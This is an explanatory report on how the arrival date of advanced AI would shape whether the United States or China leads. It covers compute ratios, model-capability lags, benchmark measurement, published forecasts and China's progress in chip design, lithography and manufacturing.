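# How the arrival date of advanced AI changes which nations or firms lead

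## What does it mean to lead in AI, and who leads at the end of 2026?

The United States and China are the two main contenders in artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the strongest AI models, which are trained programs such as Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek's V4, come from companies in these two countries. At the end of 2026, American companies have better models and many times more AI chips. Chinese companies are some months behind, but they supply several of the models that software developers use most.

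Much of the contest's importance comes from the possibility that advanced AI will come next. Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including research on AI itself. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. Its arrival date is the year AI becomes able to do AI research without human researchers, which may be a few years or a few decades away. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. A country's frontier lead is the number of months it takes for a follower's best model to match what the leader's best model could do.

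Which nations or firms lead may depend on when advanced AI arrives, because each contender's supply of chips, electricity, factories, skilled people and money grows at a different speed. A ranking that holds in 2028 may not hold in 2040. An early arrival would favour the United States and its present leading companies, which have most of the chips. A late arrival would give China time to make its own chips and newcomers time to overtake today's leading companies. If the leader has R times as much of an input as the follower, and the follower's annual growth factor is g times the leader's, the follower catches up after ln R / ln g years. With R = 9 and g = 1.5, that takes about five and a half years. If the leader's supply grows at least as fast as the follower's, the follower never catches up.

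Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution publication Freedom Frequency, that compute is China's great constraint, and that without that constraint China "would enjoy almost every other advantage against the United States". He once concluded that China was better placed in the long run, but he has moved away from that view over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute keeps widening.

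### Four senses of leading

Leading in AI can mean that a country has the best model, the most compute, the widest use of AI in its economy, or the largest share of world markets for its products.

The United States leads in AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. An American model also led in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record, 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

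The United States also leads in compute, and by a much wider margin. By Epoch's count, 72 percent of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent went to China.

Use in the economy is harder to rank because no single measure covers it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026), put the use of generative AI at 53 percent of the population overall and 61 percent in Singapore, which suggests that a small rich state can do well on adoption without building a frontier model. The same index ranks Switzerland first in AI researchers and developers per head, according to The Next Web (2026). China has a good claim to lead if use means robots and factories. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, writes that China is strong in the physical world, while American companies dominate frontier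 models.

Market share depends on what one counts. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models. In the month to early October 2026, the most-used model there was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure usage. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with about 55 trillion, and models from Tencent and Xiaomi also ranked high. But OpenRouter is only one channel, and token counts don't reflect differences in price. Wang notes that American labs earn far more revenue.

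Leading in one sense can also help a rival lead in another. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. When a data centre full of Nvidia chips serves a Chinese model to a customer in a third country, the United States gains in hardware and China in model adoption.

### What China is trying to win

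Brookings, an American think tank, disputes the idea that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, but Brookings says Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole are pursuing several goals at once: efficient models, adoption, and the integration of AI into the rest of the economy. Wang adds that Beijing has focused explicitly on manufacturing, and that some Chinese researchers expect to reach general intelligence sooner by combining models with robots than by improving models alone. Public opinion makes adoption easier. In a Stanford survey that Wang cites, 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

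China's focus on efficiency and adoption seems to be partly a response to not being able to buy enough chips. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, according to Brookings, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the Chinese labs' shortage of compute to American export controls and limited capital. That shortage gives the labs a strong reason to make models that need less compute. Efficiency and adoption may still be the better strategy for a country that expects advanced AI to arrive late, since a decade of AI in factories adds to the money and industrial capacity available later. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, factory robots will probably not have added much to either.

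*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an essay for American policymakers, likewise divides the contest into five races, only one of which is the race for AGI. It calls the American lead in that race fragile and suggests that being first may not decide who leads once powerful models become easy to obtain.

### How much more compute the United States has

Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range between about 7 to 1 and 10 to 1. Epoch's shares of installed chips, 72 percent for the US and 10 percent for China, give a ratio of about 7 to 1, which is also Wang's figure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, uses 9 to 1. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary, starts from 10 to 1.

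Any such ratio depends on whether one counts chips by location or by user. Counting by user gives China a larger share, because Chinese companies also run work on chips outside the country. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in nearby countries and smugglers bringing others into China. A count by location misses the rented chips, and smuggled chips are hard for anyone to count. The ratio by user is more relevant to who can build the best model, but location matters more to who could keep computing in a crisis, since a government can cut off access to rented chips.

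The United States has an even larger lead in private AI investment, which reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Caixin Global's account of the Stanford index. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023. Despite this investment, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with most of the drop in the last year, according to The Next Web's report on the same index.

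### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

American models' lead over the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shrank during the first half of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed American frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

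By November, estimates of the American lead had grown again. Wang puts it at six to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it may reach nine months as export controls take effect and American labs crack down on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parekh describes the lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. The last two estimates are partly predictions about measures that Washington and the labs took that same month, so nobody has yet seen their full effect in a model. Some Chinese experts think the gap is much smaller. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months, about one generation of models.

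The American lead looks smaller when measured in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence compares the best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, a language model benchmark. The American lead averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year to spring 2026, then fell to 9 percent in May and a record low of 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, with DeepSeek scoring 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). That comparison doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, which came out a month later.

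### Why a gap of 3 percent can also be a gap of many months

A gap between AI models can be measured in test scores or in months, and the conversion between the two depends on how fast the frontier is moving. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 points in early 2026, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5, and the lag was four months. GPT-5 scores 150 on that index, so the same gap can be described as "four months behind" or "about 5 percent behind", although the percentage means little in itself because the scale has no natural zero.

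LiveBench adds a complication of its own, because nobody can score above 100. The statistical model behind Epoch's index, item response theory, makes the effect precise. It sets a model's chance of answering a question correctly at

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test and a the slope, which expresses how sharply the test separates models of similar strength. Take two models for which a times the difference in capability equals 1. On a test where the weaker one scores 50 percent, the stronger scores 73. On an easier test where the weaker one scores 95, the stronger scores 98. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, and the gap has shrunk from 23 points to 3.

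This compression affects DeepSeek's score of 81.1, but it hides less than half of the difference, because the curve around 82 percent is still about 60 percent as steep as in the middle. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14 percent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost. The gap is clearer in the ranking, where V4.1 Flash stood sixth and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

The choice of test probably matters more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) examined one case, Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, none tested very long texts or cybersecurity skills, and none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath,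 a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model seven months older.

The measured lag therefore depended on the index. On the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which leans heavily towards agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary score for the Epoch index, which weights tests by difficulty, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A lag of a month or two fairly describes everyday usefulness to a programmer that summer, but it understates the lag in the ability to do new research, which decides who reaches advanced AI first. The lag was also longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found in October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months before.

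Bloomberg's and Stanford's figures also differ, which is a reason not to read much into any one percentage. According to China Daily, Stanford's index had the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, when the lead in Bloomberg's series was still somewhere between 15 and 9 percent.

The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. Most published lags are backward measures, which count the time since the American frontier stood where the best Chinese model stands today. The frontier lead proper is the time until the follower matches what the leader has now, and it is longer than the backward gap when the leader is speeding up. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the backward measure, but projected that Chinese models would take 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14, to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026.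 That projection extrapolates from fitted trend lines, and the score for Mythos Preview was itself an estimate. Even so, it is one reason to think that the lower estimates in circulation understate the lead.

The real gap may also be larger than public models show, because comparing them leaves out the systems that leading labs use internally, which are the ones that would speed up their own research. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 argues that American labs test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add another month to the gap.

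### Why ten times the compute does not give ten times the lead

Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than America's ninefold advantage in compute would produce if compute translated directly into progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. At that rate, China would need a little over three doublings, or about 28 months, to reach the present American level of compute.

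Part of the American lead in compute is lost because several labs share the national total. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The advantage shrinks further because research does not parallelise well. Researchers learn less from ten experiments run at once than from ten run in sequence, since each result helps them choose the next experiment. Parrack reckons that 3.5 times the compute yields research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to a square-root rule. By that rule, even a single American lab with nine times its rival's compute would move only three times as fast.

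A lab that worked 1.9 times as fast as its follower would extend its lead by nearly six months a year, because the follower would cover only a little over six months of the leader's path in that time. But between 2023 and 2025, the gap fluctuated around seven months. The comparison is rough because the compute ratio changed over those years, but it suggests that something helps followers keep up. Following is easier than leading because the leader's products show which directions work. Distillation also helps, though scaling01 concedes that nobody outside the labs knows how much.

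A single training run also takes only a small part of a nation's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can therefore burden a whole ecosystem much more easily than they can stop one particular run. For example, according to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, used 5 × 10^26, more than a hundred times as many, though it labels that figure speculative. The two models scored 145 and 147.

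So the American advantage in compute affects how many copies of the best model can work at once more than it affects the model's quality. Parrack estimates that if both sides' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in offices, laboratories or the armed forces. The ratio would be higher if China put half of its compute into research and the United States used only the same amount for research. Counting China's total compute as one unit and the American total as nine, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

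The effect of extra compute on research speed can also change. While human researchers choose and interpret the experiments, a shortage of researchers soon limits what extra chips can add. As models take over that work, chips increasingly substitute for researchers, and Parrack expects the same compute advantage to speed up research more than it did before. A nine-to-one advantage would then matter more when advanced AI arrives than the modest gap between today's models suggests.

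## How do forecasts of the leader change with the date?

Forecasters who have compared arrival dates expect the United States to lead if advanced AI arrives within a few years, but they are less sure of this for later dates. If it arrives in 2045, they think China is about as likely to lead as the United States. Few people have published a view, and most of their numbers are guesses. Their reasoning is more useful than the numbers, and enough time has passed to check some of it.

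### An argument from 2020

In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, whether he should plan for transformative AI to arrive early or late (kokotajlod 2020, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*). In the discussion, he suggested that the longer it took to arrive, the more likely Asia was to build it before the West. He expected resources to become more important than ideas, so that building AI would be more like building a large dam than inventing something. He also thought that conditions in the United States might deteriorate, and that American algorithmic ideas would reach China in less than a year on average.

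Another forum member disagreed, arguing that China's population was only four times as large and that Western countries still produced far more breakthroughs. This person also thought that governments and other big organisations were good at carrying out one large plan but bad at trying many clever ideas quickly.

Kokotajlo's guess about how fast ideas spread has held up well, since Chinese models have on average trailed American ones by less than a year. He was also right that resources would become the main constraint, but the scarce resource has been advanced chips, which depend on American and allied technology. So the constraint he expected to help Asia has so far helped the United States.

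### The forecast in *Why America Wins*

Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2027 and 2028. China stays three to six months behind the United States throughout. Many readers thought that this underestimated China. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replied in spring 2025 with *Why America Wins*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote or co-wrote the reply.

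The reply rests on the project's estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and on its expectation that those shares would stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made their compute about 60 percent more expensive. Together, these figures imply that the United States was adding about 6.4 times as much compute as China. That is higher than the existing ratio of five to one, so a slowly widening gap would have been a better forecast than a steady one.

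In the scenario, a fivefold advantage in compute gives the United States a lead of only a few months because China pools its compute. From 2026, China puts two thirds of its chips, 10 percent of the world total, into a single national project. American compute stays divided among projects. The largest has 15 to 20 percent of the world total, so it has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival.

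The project also argued that Chinese talent could not close the gap. In its model of AI research, AI systems add the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, but limited compute means that progress speeds up only 25-fold. It concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make little difference. That seems too strong. If the relationship follows a simple power law, four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, which is as much as Parrack thinks a leading American lab gains from its extra compute. The project makes a better argument when it says that China may not have a talent advantage at all, because America recruits from the whole world.

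By the end of 2026 the United States had seven to ten times China's compute, instead of the five times the project had expected. Astral Codex Ten had already described the advantage as growing in late 2025. Most of the difference from the forecast comes from China having a smaller share of the world's AI chips than the project assumed, though some may come from different ways of counting.

The forecast of the lag was about right in early 2026, but most of the latest estimates exceed it. One reason the lag is not shorter may be that China has not pooled its compute. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese labs, compared with three leading American labs. Having so many labs may help China in other ways, but it leaves each one with few chips.

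The project conceded that China would be in a strong position if rapid self-improvement did not begin until the 2030s. It expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if export controls were poorly enforced, and a strong American lead to last until 2035 or beyond if they were strictly enforced. The lead's near disappearance is easy to reach if China pools its chips, because its national project would have to outgrow its American rival by only 14 to 26 percent a year to draw level between 2027 and 2030. Closing a fivefold gap between the two countries in the same period would require China to outgrow the United States by 71 percent a year.

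### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill estimated the probability of different leaders for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated. They wanted to know whether people trying to make AI go well should focus on early or late arrivals, which depends partly on who would be in charge.

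If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, they think one of today's leading American labs will very likely have built it. By the end of 2035, the United States is still the probable leader, but China has a substantial chance of leading instead, especially if it can make its own chips. By the end of 2045, they consider the two countries about equally likely to lead.

MacAskill estimated the chance that the United States wins the race to AGI. Taylor estimated the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that it could dominate all others. A country could win the race without gaining this advantage.

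| Estimate, in percent | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins the race (MacAskill) | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| Any country gains a decisive advantage (MacAskill) | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| US gains a decisive advantage (Taylor) | 85 | 55 | 35 |
| China gains a decisive advantage (Taylor) | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Taylor and MacAskill call their note rough research and its calculation back-of-the-envelope. They say they could have reached a different view of which date is best if they had made the estimates on a different day.

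The two forecasts are closer for the United States than for China. This comparison assumes that only these two countries can win, and that the winner's chance of a decisive advantage is the same for both. Multiplying MacAskill's first two rows then gives the United States an 86, 60 and 30 percent chance of a decisive advantage at the three dates, close to Taylor's figures. China's chances are about 5, 15 and 30 percent, roughly half of Taylor's figures. The forecasts differ because MacAskill thinks it more likely at later dates that nobody will dominate, while Taylor still gives an 85 percent chance in 2045 that one of the two countries will.

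MacAskill puts the chance of an American win at 95 percent if advanced AI arrives in 2027, 80 percent if it arrives in 2035, and 50 percent if it arrives in 2045. If the odds shrink by a constant percentage each year between those dates, the chance would be 91 percent for arrival in 2030. Each year of delay would lower the chance by about one percentage point around 2027 and by two or three points around 2035. On these numbers, whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2030 hardly affects the chance that the United States leads.

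Forethought gives two reasons for the decline. First, the United States controls the hardware supply chain today, and China has more time to build its own if AI arrives late. Second, the date affects what drives takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, whether by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to produce more chips. Software improves fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff would consist mostly of software progress in American labs. A later one is more likely to depend on producing chips in large numbers, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly.

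### Other forecasts leave out the arrival date

Forethought's note seems to be the only published source that gives probabilities for which country would lead if advanced AI arrived at different dates. Other forecasts are either for a fixed calendar year, regardless of whether advanced AI has arrived by then, or assume an early arrival and vary the policy.

Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that China is unlikely to surpass American AI leadership for any sustained period by 2030, the year by which Beijing wants to lead the world. It expected a very close contest in which Chinese models might sometimes be ahead. The forecast is weak evidence about who would lead if advanced AI arrived in 2030, because the country that leads in a year of ordinary progress may not be the one whose lab first automates research.

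Anthropic's *2028* (2026) assumes transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 and describes two possible outcomes. If Washington tightens export controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months. If it does neither, Chinese labs come close to American labs or overtake them. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter controls, so its scenarios are partly an argument for a policy. They still suggest that policy between now and 2028 could change the lead more than moving the arrival date by a few years would.

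In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend more conditional forecasts, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Their survey of the field also shows why it matters who would lead at later dates. Some heads of leading labs expected AGI within one to four years, but prediction markets and compute-based models put the central estimate in the 2030s, and the median in the latest large expert survey was 2047.

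### When China could draw level in compute

How long the American compute advantage lasts depends mostly on growth rates that nobody knows. Suppose the United States has eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2026 and American compute doubles every year. If Chinese compute triples every year, the ratio between the two shrinks by a factor of 1.5 annually, and China draws level in about five years (ln 8 / ln 1.5). If Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold every year, China needs about nine years, and if it only doubles, China never catches up.

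| Yearly growth of Chinese compute | US to China, end of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 3.6 to 1 | About equal | 1 to 4.8 |
| Grows 2.5-fold | 5.1 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Doubles | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The United States keeps a large advantage through 2028 in all three cases, but by 2035 the outcome could range from an eightfold American advantage to a nearly fivefold Chinese one. Forecasts for an early arrival can therefore be fairly confident even if the assumed growth rates are wrong, while forecasts for 2035 depend on getting those rates right.

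The starting ratio matters less. If the true ratio were 16 to 1, China would need 1.7 more years in the first case and 3.1 more in the second. An error that large is possible, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses that its estimate could vary widely.

American compute may also grow faster than the example assumes. If it grew about 2.5-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate for new AI capacity, and Chinese compute tripled each year, China would need more than 11 years to catch up.

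China's own chip production is not yet catching up. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain well behind through 2030 even if it and China's memory makers meet their targets. If China had to rely on domestic chips, the five- or nine-year period would not have started yet.

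Imports of American chips can narrow the gap much faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than 4 times as much if Washington let Nvidia sell its B30A chip there. Starting from those ratios, and again assuming that Chinese additions triple each year while American ones double, China would match American additions after eight and a half years without the imports and less than three and a half with them.

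Pooling could also bring the date forward. If China put two thirds of its compute into one project, as the AI Futures Project assumed, and the largest American project had 20 to 27 percent of American compute, an eightfold gap between the countries would become a gap of 2.4 to 3.2 times between the projects. With Chinese compute tripling, the Chinese project would match the American one in compute in two to three years. It would still need time to catch up in models, where it would start several months behind.

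### Why today's leads predict less about a late arrival

A late arrival would also be evidence that advanced AI is hard to build. If nobody has automated AI research by 2040, the methods and amounts of compute that looked promising in 2026 were probably not enough. Today's leaders are ahead in those methods and in compute, so their lead is a weaker guide to who will be ahead in 2040.

Sarma and colleagues find the same link in expert opinion. People who expect AGI by the early 2030s tend to think that current architectures need only incremental improvements. Those who expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s tend to think it needs some specific new ideas, and those who expect it in the 2050s or later tend to think that deep learning, the method behind all today's leading models, will reach fundamental limits. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that AGI's development is much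 easier to predict if it comes soon. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* warns that researchers preparing for a late arrival have to speculate about conditions that may be quite different from today's.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that today's methods are enough to build advanced AI. If they are, it has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and the United States has a 90 percent chance of leading because it has the most chips. If they aren't, those chances fall to 20 percent and 60 percent.

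If AI arrives by 2035, there is then an 80 percent chance that today's methods were enough, and the American chance of leading is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent. If AI has not arrived by 2035, the weights are reversed and the chance is 66 percent. This is a drop of 18 points, even though the example does not assume that China grows faster. Selection alone could thus produce a decline as large as the one MacAskill expects between 2027 and 2035.

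The selection effect makes the United States a less certain leader, but it doesn't always favour China. If AI is late because it needs far more compute than anyone has today, the country that can build factories and power stations fastest has the advantage, as Kokotajlo expected in 2020. If it is late because it needs a new idea, his critic's argument about Western research becomes more relevant, and the idea could also come from a third country. MacAskill's numbers cover only the United States and China, so greater uncertainty pushes them towards 50 percent each. With more contenders, both chances would be lower. The United States would still keep some advantage, since its data centres would probably be useful for many new methods.

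### When policy causes the delay

The selection effect applies when AI is late because it is hard to build, not because governments or companies hold it back. Suppose that today's methods would produce advanced AI in 2029, but the United States and China agree to wait until 2035. The late date would be no evidence against those methods, and today's leads in them would still count. In the invented example, the American chance would fall from 90 percent only by whatever China gained from six more years of growth.

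How much those six years matter depends on how fast each country's compute grows. If Chinese compute tripled every year while American compute doubled, China would be ahead well before 2035. If both doubled, the delay would not change the ratio between them. The fall in MacAskill's estimate from 95 to 80 percent is a poor measure of how much an agreed eight-year delay would weaken the United States' position, because it reflects both China's growth and what a naturally late arrival would reveal about the technology. A delay that only one country followed would have a different effect, since the other would keep working on its models.

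Some causes of delay would also directly affect who leads. Almost all advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a war there would slow AI development everywhere while cutting off the chips that the American lead depends on. If advanced AI arrived in 2035 after such a war, that would probably favour China more than if it arrived in the same year after a decade of slow research.

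## How soon could China make enough advanced chips of its own?

China will probably be able to mass-produce AI chips without foreign parts by the early to mid-2030s, but it probably won't make the most advanced kinds before the late 2030s. Until it no longer needs foreign suppliers, its compute is unlikely to triple every year without continued imports of chips or parts.

An AI chip has two main parts. The processor die, a thin piece of silicon, does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory beside it supplies the data. Usually one company designs the die, another prints it on a silicon wafer, a third makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the parts. Chinese firms can do all of this to some degree, but they are far behind in the machines that print circuits, and they make little high-bandwidth memory.

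### Design

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese counterpart. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is rated to do half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. Part of the gap comes from the chip's design, but much of it comes from the limits of what Chinese factories can manufacture.

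Developers also find Huawei's software hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, counted 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90 percent of them trained on Western hardware. Software is probably easier to fix than manufacturing, because every lab that has to use Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can correct.

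### What extreme ultraviolet lithography does

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits on a wafer. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

feature size = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is a factor that depends on the factory's process, here about 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and put a layer of water above the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. These immersion machines can print features of about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, so they can print features of about 12 nm.

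Factories can print finer patterns with DUV by multipatterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses this method to make its most advanced chips. The industry calls them 7 nm chips, though the term now refers to a generation of chips and not a measured width.

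EUV light is hard to produce and use. In machines made by the Dutch company ASML, a laser hits droplets of tin, which turn into plasma and give off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Less than 1 percent of its energy reaches the wafer, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It shipped its first test machine in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. As Low, Turner and Dean (2026) explain in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, investment from its big customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung helped ASML get through the wait. Its Japanese rivals Canon and Nikon never got EUV to work commercially. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has tied the most important suppliers to itself.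 The German company Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that works only for ASML, and ASML bought the maker of its light source in 2013. A Chinese competitor would therefore have to replace the suppliers as well as ASML. China has no ASML EUV machine, because the Netherlands blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure.

### China's own lithography machines

China started producing immersion DUV machines in 2026. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). SMIC and two other chipmakers will test the first ones. The Financial Times compared an earlier Chinese machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, with a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical components still come from Japan. Nobody has shown the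 new machines in public or published their speed, so it is unclear whether a factory could use them for mass production.

China also has a prototype EUV machine, which a government programme coordinated by Huawei finished in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produces EUV light, but by August 2026 it had not printed a chip. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic.

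One obstacle is the power of the light source, since weaker light takes longer to print a wafer. The light sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts, and a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). An exposure at that power would take about 40 times as long as on ASML's machines. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years, but experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

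### Wafers and yield

TSMC of Taiwan makes the processor dies for Nvidia and most other American chip designers. The process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors in each square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's best process in mass production. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it prints. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield, or share of dies that work, is

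Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei has cut the size of its Ascend dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which in this example would double the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

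Die size may partly explain why published yields differ so much. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield below 50 percent for its 7 nm process and TSMC's at 90 percent. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's large Ascend dies and probably 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's.

SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

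Even so, SMIC can probably print enough dies for millions of AI chips a year. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, expected SMIC's advanced factories to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, so the 2026 rate would give 58 million dies a year before defects. At a yield of 12.5 percent, the middle of IFP's range, about 7 million would work. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies, so these would be enough for 3.6 million chips. SMIC uses much of its capacity for phone chips, but could shift more to AI chips if Huawei had enough memory.

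### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and from Micron, an American company. China's main producer is CXMT, whose HBM is about two generations behind theirs.

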